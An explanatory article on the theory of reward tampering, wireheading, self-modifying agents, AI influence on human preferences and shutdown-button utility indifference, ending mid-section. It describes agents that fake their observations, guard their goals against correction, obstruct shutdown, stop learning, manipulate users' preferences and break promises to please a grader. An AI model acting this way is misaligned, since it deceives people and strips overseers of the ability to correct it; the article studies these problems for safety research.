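# From reward tampering to changeable human preferences: what the theory of self-modifying agents says about AI that alters what people want

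## Two reward functions that can change: the machine's and the person's

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical score, called the reward. A reward function assigns these scores to situations. The standard theory assumes that this function is fixed, but two lines of research have dropped that assumption. One studies agents that can alter their own reward function. The other studies AI systems whose reward comes from people's reactions and whose actions can alter what those people like and believe. Formally, the two problems look much alike, because in both an action can change the standard by which it will later be judged.

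### Markov decision processes and the reward parameter

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each step from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon.

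*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example in which an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In the simplified version used here, the goal area starts empty, one diamond and one rock lie beside it, and the agent has three steps. At each step it can push in the diamond, push in the rock, or wait. After each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. Every move succeeds, so all transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The best policy is to push in the diamond at once and then wait, which earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Pushing in the rock at the second step would reduce the total to 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

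In a real machine, the worth of a diamond and the worth of a rock would be two numbers stored somewhere. Call the pair θ, the reward parameter, and write the reward as R(s; θ):

R(s; θ) = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

So far θ has been (+1, −1). The notation treats the reward function as a variable that has a value at each time step and can be changed by events in the world. In one version of the grid, each of the two numbers is on a floor tile and switches between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on that tile. Suppose the agent in the small example can likewise use a step to flip θ_rock from −1 to +1.

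| Plan | Scored by the θ in force at each step | Scored throughout by the θ at the start |
|---|---|---|
| diamond, wait, wait | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| diamond, flip θ_rock, rock | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the reward it receives, so its best plan is to flip the switch and push in a rock that nobody wanted. Everitt and colleagues get the same result on the full grid, where an optimal standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With a horizon of only two steps, however, flipping the switch gains nothing, because collecting the diamond and then waiting earns 2 and no plan earns more.

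### The same sums with a person

θ can also stand for a human being's outlook. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use it for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates things: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Their first example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to disregard all that and order fast food. In a second telling, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she eats badly without guilt, and she is truly content.

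The same arithmetic applies to Alice as to the diamonds. Suppose the assistant manages her standing weekly order, where each item stays on the order once added. Alice currently values a healthy dish at +1 a week and a burger at −1, but a week of reassurance would change the burger's value to +1. Over three weeks, adding a healthy dish, then reassuring her, then adding a burger earns 4 if each week's Alice scores her own week, and 2 if first-week Alice scores all three. Adding the healthy dish and leaving her opinions alone earns 3 either way.

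Everitt and colleagues had already made the connection in passing, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They count this as present-day algorithms tampering with their own reward, if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content.

### Which θ scores the result?

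When an action changes θ, someone has to choose which θ the agent should use to score what happens afterward. Five answers recur in the literature.

- The later θ. Each outcome gets its score from the reward function in force when the outcome arrives. A variant scores the whole history by the θ that the person ends up with.
- The present θ. Whenever the agent makes a choice, it scores all future outcomes by the reward function in force at that moment. If θ then changes, the agent's standard changes with it from the next choice on.
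- The starting θ. The reward function in force at the beginning scores everything, for good, whatever happens to it afterwards.
- The θ that would have occurred without the agent. The agent estimates how the reward function would have developed had it done nothing, or had it followed some fixed harmless routine, and scores the actual outcomes by that.
- A fixed true θ. One reward function is the right one, perhaps what the designers intended or what the person would want if free of cognitive biases, and the agent scores by its best estimate of it.

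In the diamond example, only the later θ favors flipping the switch. The other four favor the diamond and two waits, provided the designers really want diamonds. These four lead to different actions when θ changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose that after the first week Alice moves in with friends and comes to like burgers without any influence from her assistant. An assistant that scores by the present θ adds a burger in the second week. So does one that scores by the θ that would have occurred without it, since Alice would have moved anyway. An assistant that scores by the starting θ keeps refusing to add one, because it follows preferences Alice no longer has. The fixed true θ doesn't determine what the assistant should do until someone decides whether the old Alice or the new one was right about burgers.

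Carroll and colleagues hold that the normative question remains even if θ is made part of the state. Doing so gives an ordinary MDP with one unchanging reward function over the enlarged states. But to write down that function, one must first choose how it uses θ, and each choice assumes one of the answers above.

### Tampering, gaming and ordinary learning

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by an agent on its own reward process, and it takes two forms. In the first, the agent interferes with the implemented reward function, which is the one the machine computes and may differ from the one its designers intended. Flipping θ_rock is an example. In the second, the agent interferes with the information that reaches the function, so it can collect undeserved reward without changing θ. For instance, it might hold a photograph of a diamond in front of the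 camera that counts diamonds.

Gaming a badly written reward function is different from tampering with it. If the designers had rewarded the agent each time a diamond crossed the line into the goal area, the agent could push one diamond in and out all day. The reward process would be working as built, but the rule would be flawed. *Reward hacking* is the usual umbrella term for both problems, though usage is loose. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking and notes that some frameworks also include gaming.

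The first form of tampering has an older name, *wireheading*, which fits the experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). In Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a rat pressed a lever about every five seconds to stimulate its brain. Olds also described a rat that, after 24 hours without food, stopped halfway along a maze arm for the stimulation and never went on to the food.

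Tampering is harder to distinguish from ordinary learning than from gaming. Much learning leaves θ unchanged, as when the agent finds out which pushes get a diamond into the goal area. But designers often want θ to change. In the full grid, the agent starts with a mistaken reward function that favors rocks, and a user corrects it whenever the agent passes by. Walking past the user counts as learning, but a detour around the user counts as tampering, even though it leaves θ unchanged. The detour is tampering because the designers assumed the agent would not avoid the user, and their hopes for the reward function depended on that assumption.

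A standard MDP contains no such condition, so Everitt and colleagues point out that you cannot tell from the MDP alone whether an agent is tampering. Carroll and colleagues run into the same difficulty with people. They keep the numbers in an example fixed but change the story around them, and find that influence that looked objectionable can then look desirable. In both cases, the judgment of what is inappropriate has to come from outside the model.

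### Incentives and trained systems

Much of the theory concerns instrumental goals, which are things worth bringing about as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues count an event as an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's reward. Flipping θ_rock meets both conditions when the agent has three steps, but only the first when it has two.

The test does not refer to how the agent was built or what goes on inside it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe incentives as secondary objectives that a goal and an environment together induce. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards. *Agent Incentives* (2021) turns this description of incentives into a definition that quantifies over all optimal policies, and applies it to a system that chooses content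 for users and can gain by influencing their opinions. Such a result describes what optimal policies would do, but does not show whether training will produce one. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) acknowledges that the analysis predicts behavior only "imperfectly", on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) goes much further, arguing that an agent trained with reward need not come to seek it. In the common training methods it addresses, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can will mostly have its trash-related habits strengthened. It may later work out that a button delivers the reward, but its training hasn't given it a habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner gives no weight here to theorems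 that guarantee convergence to the policy with the most reward, because they require more thorough exploration than any agent in the real world could survive. The essay does allow that an agent could come to seek reward. If the agent already has thoughts about reward when reward arrives, training can strengthen those too, and a broad mix of tasks may favor them because they are useful on every task.

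Evidence on this from language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They finetuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents about the model's grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, others that it rewards honesty. The copies were then tested on tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For a late snapshot, copies taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate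 the result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a single model, so it hardly overturns the o3 finding, but it gives some reason to doubt that every training run has this result. Breaking a promise to get a higher score is also well short of altering the grader. Analysing incentives alone cannot show which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research, which took part in the o3 study, has since published a formal framework for measuring this, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

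### Where the two cases differ

The shared notation hides at least two differences between Alice and a memory cell. The first is that people act on their preferences. A stored number affects only the score, but if Alice's tastes change, she shops differently, gives her assistant different instructions and persuades her friends to agree with her. Changing her θ therefore also changes the rest of the world. Several of the guarantees in the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues depend on an assumption that rules this out, namely that the reward function is "private" to the agent, meaning it cannot directly affect the state.

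People also change their minds for good reasons. Alice might stop worrying about burgers because a doctor has shown her that her fears were groundless. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence on the person may be the main reason to have a teaching assistant or therapy chatbot. A machine's θ can be judged against its designers' intentions, and it is wrong if it has drifted away from them. It is much less clear what standard could be used to judge the change in Alice, who sincerely approves afterwards of what her assistant did but might have called it manipulation beforehand.

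## Agents that can rewrite their own goals, 2003 to 2016

An agent that can edit its own program can also edit the part that holds its goals. Between 2003 and 2016, several researchers tried to work out whether it would do so, and under what conditions one could prove that it wouldn't. Most of them used a utility function, u, in place of the reward function used in reinforcement learning. A utility function scores a whole history of actions and observations, and reward is the special case in which the score is the latest reward received. Replacing u is like flipping θ_rock in the diamond grid, except that the agent may be able to install any function.

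### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The search pairs candidate rewrites with attempted proofs until it reaches a proof of this inequality:

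utility of running the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of leaving the code as it is, already includes the value of every rewrite the search might find later, because leaving the code alone lets the search continue. If the inequality holds, then making the first rewrite that passes is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The proof also has to account for everything the new code will later do to itself, so later rewrites need no separate safeguard. These results are all relative to the axioms. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this strength leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

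The utility function is code too, so the machine can rewrite it. But the machine calculates both sides of the inequality with its present utility function, so it can adopt a new one only if the change is an improvement by the present one. This is a case of scoring by the present θ. It doesn't guarantee interesting behavior. Schmidhuber remarks that in some dull environments, repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, is the most rewarding course. The machine might then delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

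### Why an agent would guard its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function, even if it isn't a Gödel machine. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its current goal. If it changed that goal, its later actions would serve the new goal and usually do less for the current one, so the change is a loss by the agent's current standard. A lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from an arsonist and ends up with the goal of burning books. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an upgrade that would have it play checkers as well,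 because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro doubted that forbidding self-modification outright would achieve much. Designers could lock an agent out of its own machine code, or give it something like nausea at the thought of changing itself. But if the change would serve its goals, the agent could still build a second agent to do the forbidden work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that.

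The lecture allows for three exceptions in which an agent might change its own utility function. An agent's utility function might be about itself, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Such an agent does best by overwriting the stored function with zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of a bulky utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent facing threats might make itself value revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and let its opponents see the change. That can deter them from attacking, which serves the agent's original goals. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting of the three. Self-Aware Systems adds cases in which an agent accepts new goals under pressure. A very poor system might take a marketer's money in return for adopting the goal of promoting the marketer's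 products, and a defeated military system would prefer partly altered goals to destruction.

In the lecture, Omohundro attributes wireheading to how designers formulate the goal. A chess robot will have a register that records how many games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing chess. If its utility concerns games won in the world, Omohundro holds, the problem doesn't arise. But the robot can learn about those games only through its inputs, and a capable agent can interfere with those too.

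### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this interference with a device called the delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function d to every observation before the agent receives it. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent's action includes the code for d, so at each step the agent both acts on the world and decides what it will see. The agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized and uncomputable agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its history so far.

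| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | a reward signal that arrives with each observation | sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | produces the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting the next observation correctly | shows itself a predictable sequence |
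| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | avoids using the box consistently |

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability P to its environment containing a delusion box, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box then gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that a world without a box always gives the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds, and exploring can raise P above it.

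The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it wrote the box's program itself, so the box's output rules out few possibilities, while the real environment can still surprise it. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2012) was less satisfied in *Model-based Utility Functions*, since most designers will want an agent that does something other than seek knowledge. He also pointed out that the arguments about the other agents, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

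Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own observations. Faking observations does not change the machine's utility function. If that function adds up reward inputs, the machine can soundly prove that faking higher rewards raises its utility.

The two researchers also considered agents that change themselves in a companion paper of the same year, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*. In it, the environment can read the agent's code, and the agent can rewrite that code, possibly into code that no longer optimizes its utility. They treat that outcome as a kind of death. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* credits them with a thought experiment in which an agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, on the condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except one default action. A utility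 maximizer accepts, and if it was mistaken about the offer, it can no longer correct the mistake.

The delusion paper also lets the environment write to the agent's code. In the simplest case, the environment either leaves the reinforcement-learning agent alone or turns it into a simpleton, which always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero. The box delivers a reward of 1 at every step while the original code survives and 0 once it is gone. The agent's utility is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how Ring and Orseau define utility for an agent that seeks only to survive. The task that the reward was meant to encourage no longer affects what the agent does, but the agent still has a reason to fend off anyone who might reprogram it.

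### Scoring a model of the world

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, also from 2011, criticized reinforcement learning on similar grounds. In Hibbard's summary, reinforcement learning agents will alter their environment to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximizer as an alternative. Instead of a reward signal, its designers give it a utility function over whole histories of interaction, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. Dewey also considered agents that start with a pool of possible utility functions and weight each one by its probability given what they have observed.

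Even without a reward signal, the goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box, because its goal is defined by observations alone. Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. He took the idea from introspection. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he relied on a mental model to conclude that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model wrong.

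In one of his two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a bit that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever the action it has just taken matches the bit's next value. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other one, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The delusion box would let it show itself any bit it likes, but it could then no longer see the real one and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

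Hibbard gives examples but no general theorem, and the examples depend on randomness. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to protect its observations from distortion. Designers also have to specify what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and that model may contain nothing that matches the specification. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the approach also needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

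### Proposition 4 and the strict gain

An agent with a well-chosen utility function might still replace it with one that makes delusion attractive. Hibbard's Proposition 4 excludes this under certain conditions. It concerns policies that choose their own successors. Given the history h so far, a policy π returns an action a′ together with the policy π′ that will take over afterwards. Its value is

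v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o after history h and action a. The agent's policy, π\*, always picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value, and if several pairs tie, it picks one that keeps π\* whenever such a pair is among them. The proposition is that π\* always chooses itself as the successor.

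The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π\* takes action a′ and switches to a different policy π′. Since π\* switches only for a strict gain, π′ must be worth strictly more than π\* after that action. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must be worth more after at least one observation. At that point the two policies share the same history and hence the same u. Subtracting u from both values and dividing by γ shows that π′ now picks a better pair of action and successor than π\* does. But π\* picks the best pair by definition, so it cannot have switched to π′.

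Hibbard uses the same utility function, u, throughout the proof. He treats a successor with a different utility function as just a policy that will behave differently, and he scores that behavior with u. This is Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain.

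Hibbard defends the rule that an agent should modify itself only for a strict gain as common sense, since there is no point in going to the trouble of self-modification for nothing. Schmidhuber's inequality is also strict, though he gives a relaxed version in which the machine rewrites itself once it can prove that the change does no harm. Without the rule, the proof shows only that one of the best policies does not rewrite itself. Another policy with the same value might do so, and an agent that forecasts badly may assign a disastrous rewrite the same value as no rewrite.

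### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the rule about strict gains and asked what each of three kinds of agent would do. They used two models of self-modification. In policy modification, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. The action contains a name rather than the policy itself because, if every policy could select every other policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot choose them. In utility modification, the action includes a new utility function instead of a policy name, and the agent then acts on that function.

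The two models are nearly equivalent. For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches that policy, so installing the function has the same effect on behavior as installing the policy. Both models exaggerate what a real agent could do, since they allow any change at any time. This strengthens the paper's main result, because an agent that declines to misuse unlimited self-modification will not misuse a weaker form of it.

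A further assumption is modification-independence. If two histories differ only in what the agent did to its own code, the utility function must give them the same score, and the agent must expect the same observations after either. So self-modification earns no reward or punishment in itself, and the outside world doesn't react to it. Everitt and colleagues count it an advantage that designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. It may be hard to write a penalty that spares only welcome changes, such as a faster version of the same program.

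The three agents differ in how they compute the value of an action. Let h be the history so far and h′ the same history extended by the action and the next observation. Let ȟ′ be h′ with all self-modifications struck out, and let E be the expected value over the next observation. The agent plans at time t and considers an action at time k, which may be t or later:

- Hedonistic: Q(π; h, a_k) = E[u_{k+1}(ȟ′) + γ V(π; h′)]
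- Ignorant: Q_t(π; h, a_k) = E[u_t(ȟ′) + γ V_t(π; h′)]
- Realistic: Q_t(h, a_k) = E[u_t(ȟ′) + γ V_t(π_{k+1}; h′)]

V is the value of following a policy from then on. The hedonistic agent scores each step by u_{k+1}, the function the action has just installed. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step by u_t, the function they have when they plan. These two differ in the last term, where the ignorant agent assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions, whatever it installs, while the realistic agent uses π_{k+1}, the policy that will actually choose them. Later papers call the realistic agent TI-considering and the ignorant one TI-ignoring. For people, the counterpart of hedonistic scoring is the real-time reward objective.

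A small example separates the three. A robot has two steps left and does not discount. Its utility function counts the diamonds it delivers in each step. In the second step it can deliver ten diamonds or ten rocks. For the first step it has three options:

- It can take the road and deliver five diamonds.
- It can take a tunnel and deliver six, but a magnetic field there will corrupt its memory so that its utility function counts rocks instead of diamonds.
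- It can stay where it is and reprogram its utility function to return 10 whatever happens.

| First step | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Tunnel | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Reprogram | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + at most 10 |

The hedonistic robot reprograms itself. The ignorant robot takes the tunnel because it plans as if it will still be collecting diamonds when it comes out. The realistic robot foresees that it would come out collecting rocks, so it takes the road. The realistic robot delivers 15 diamonds and the ignorant one delivers 6. The hedonistic robot delivers either 0 or 10, since it no longer has any reason to prefer diamonds to rocks. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the utility function the agent had at the start, which they assume captures what the designers want.

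They prove a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent does best by always installing the utility function that returns the maximum, whatever else it does in the world. In their model no step can score more than 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that value. They give the example of a chess program that plays through a text interface with a bug that lets it change its utility function to "return 1" by typing a certain command. After that, its moves no longer affect its utility. In the worst case, its only goal is to stay in operation with the new function in place, much like the survival agents of Ring and Orseau.

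The theorem about ignorant agents is that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they install at a certain point. The agent predicts its future actions from its current policy, so the choice of successor doesn't change the prediction, and by modification-independence it has no other effect on the value. The agent therefore has no preference between a harmless successor and a ruinous one, and might damage its own circuits by accident. In the robot example, one extra diamond was enough to send the robot into the tunnel. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents built on the assumption that actions affect only the outside world. Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents, because the rule that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain keeps an indifferent agent as it is.

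If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it installs later will also be optimal by that function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at time t is optimal, and a possible successor would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, that flaw makes the successor's expected value strictly lower than the value of keeping the first policy. An optimal policy will not select that successor, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same argument applies to each later one.

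Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is close to a tautology, because the realistic value is the expected initial utility, computed with a correct forecast. They go beyond Hibbard by showing that all optimal policies are safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so an installed policy might behave badly in situations that should never come up. It also doesn't cover the agent's inputs. The realistic chess program won't replace its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will alter the chessboard program to report wins.

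### Preserving the wrong goal

A realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if the designers got it wrong, so it will resist their attempts to correct a mistake. It also protects the function when they meant it to change. If the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason, by its current function, to modify itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

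The theorem also leaves part of the earlier question about θ unanswered. In this model only the agent itself can change its utility function, and a realistic agent has no reason to make a change that matters. Scoring by the present θ therefore gives the same result as scoring by the starting θ. The results differ when something else changes θ, as when Alice moved in with friends and came to like burgers. Everitt and colleagues leave such outside changes to other work.

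Modification-independence is also a substantial restriction, and Omohundro's exceptions show where it can fail. A utility function that counts the time during which the stored function is zero depends directly on self-modification. The agent that gives itself a desire for revenge violates the other half of the assumption, that the environment does not react to the modification itself, because its opponents behave differently once they see the change. Everitt and colleagues consider that half reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly well shielded. The 2021 paper on reward tampering has a similar requirement, that the reward function be private.

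People don't meet either condition. A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes has a preference about her own preferences, and the people around her notice what she wants and adjust to it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a person would always choose to keep her current preferences, or that an assistant serving her faithfully would always preserve them.

### Small errors that grow

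All these proofs assume an agent that never makes a mistake in choosing its actions. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that whether a nearly perfect agent loses almost nothing depends on the kind of imperfection. They used the model with realistic agents and gave the agent one of four flaws, each limited in size by a small number ε. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, or it may optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future.

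Errors in what the agent knows or values do not grow through self-modification. An agent with such errors still optimizes perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standard, so it will not install a successor that is worse by that standard. If the utility function is off by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For wrong beliefs, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these bounds are 0.2 and about 1.65, compared with a maximum possible utility of 10 from any step onward. Both bounds are the same at step 100 as at step 1.

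Errors in choosing actions are another matter. Suppose the agent's first choice, including the successor it installs, is worth at most ε less than the best one. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, because of discounting. The condition on the first choice therefore guarantees only that γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and the loss at step t can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With the same numbers, the bound is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent could have earned. A mistake that looks tiny when judged from the first step can be the choice of a successor that will do great damage much later. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this bound, so the result is not just due to loose estimates.

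How alarming this is depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers value later outcomes less by the same factor, the agent never loses more than ε by their standard. But designers may well care about the distant future as much as the present and discount only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. The loss is then real, and heavier discounting makes it grow faster. The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that a typical agent would do so badly. They put a fixed limit on the size of each error and note that a model with random errors, where large ones are rare, could give quite different results.

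Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge need not help, because the agent's reasoning about its fallibility is subject to the same errors. The model also does not include a human who could correct the agent along the way, and they take their result as a further argument for research on making such correction possible. Correction would be most useful for an agent that drifts in this way, but an agent that judges by its present utility function has a reason to resist it.

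## When the reward is learned from people: manipulable feedback, 2015 to 2020

The self-modifying agents of the earlier work had a utility function from the start, and in most of the proofs only the agent could change it. Designers often cannot write down such a function for what they want, so in the 2010s many researchers had agents learn one from people's ratings, corrections and demonstrations. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it can try to influence the feedback it learns from. The agent can then change θ by influencing the person who supplies it, without editing its own code.

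*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. It could also persuade the user that the services it can most easily automate are the important ones, or that sources critical of it cannot be trusted.

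### Utility indifference

Early proposals dealt with a narrow kind of feedback, a command to shut down or accept a new goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. Like Omohundro's agents, it has a reason to guard U, and so to make the programmers believe that U and U\* are the same. A penalty for deception would give it a reason to look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues therefore wanted to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate its programmers.

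They built on an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Someone guards an AI with a finger on a detonator, and the AI has an obvious reason to take control of the explosives or of the guard. Armstrong's remedy leaves the AI's goals alone but makes it care equally about being blown up and not being blown up. Let X be a random event that sets off the explosives when X = 1. For worlds that share the same history up to X, let U(E₁) be the average utility of those with X = 1 and U(E₀) the average of those with X = 0. Each world with X = 1 then gets a corrected utility:

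v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The two averages are now equal, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of X.

Soares and colleagues apply this to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a₁, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. U_N is the utility function for normal operation and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

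U = U_N if nobody has pressed the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone has

with the compensating term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 from normal operation and 1 from shutting down, and there is a 0.5 chance that the programmers will press the button. Obstructing the button would lower that chance to 0.1, but it would also lower the value of normal operation by 1.

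| First action | Value without compensation | f(a₁) | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

Compensation removes the agent's reason to obstruct. The agent still shuts down after a press, because f does not depend on its final action and so cannot affect which final action is best. A large fixed reward for shutting down could not replace this compensation. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would want someone to press the button and might deliberately cause harm to make that happen.

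Another aim of the method, listed in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is to switch an agent seamlessly from one reward function to another, without the agent seeking or resisting the change beforehand.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in their own construction. Before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as if it were sure that nobody would press it, so it won't give up any normal utility to keep its shutdown behavior working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would reduce normal utility by 0.01. The agent leaves that feature out, even if U_S assigns a very low score to machines that keep running after a press, because f offsets the low score.

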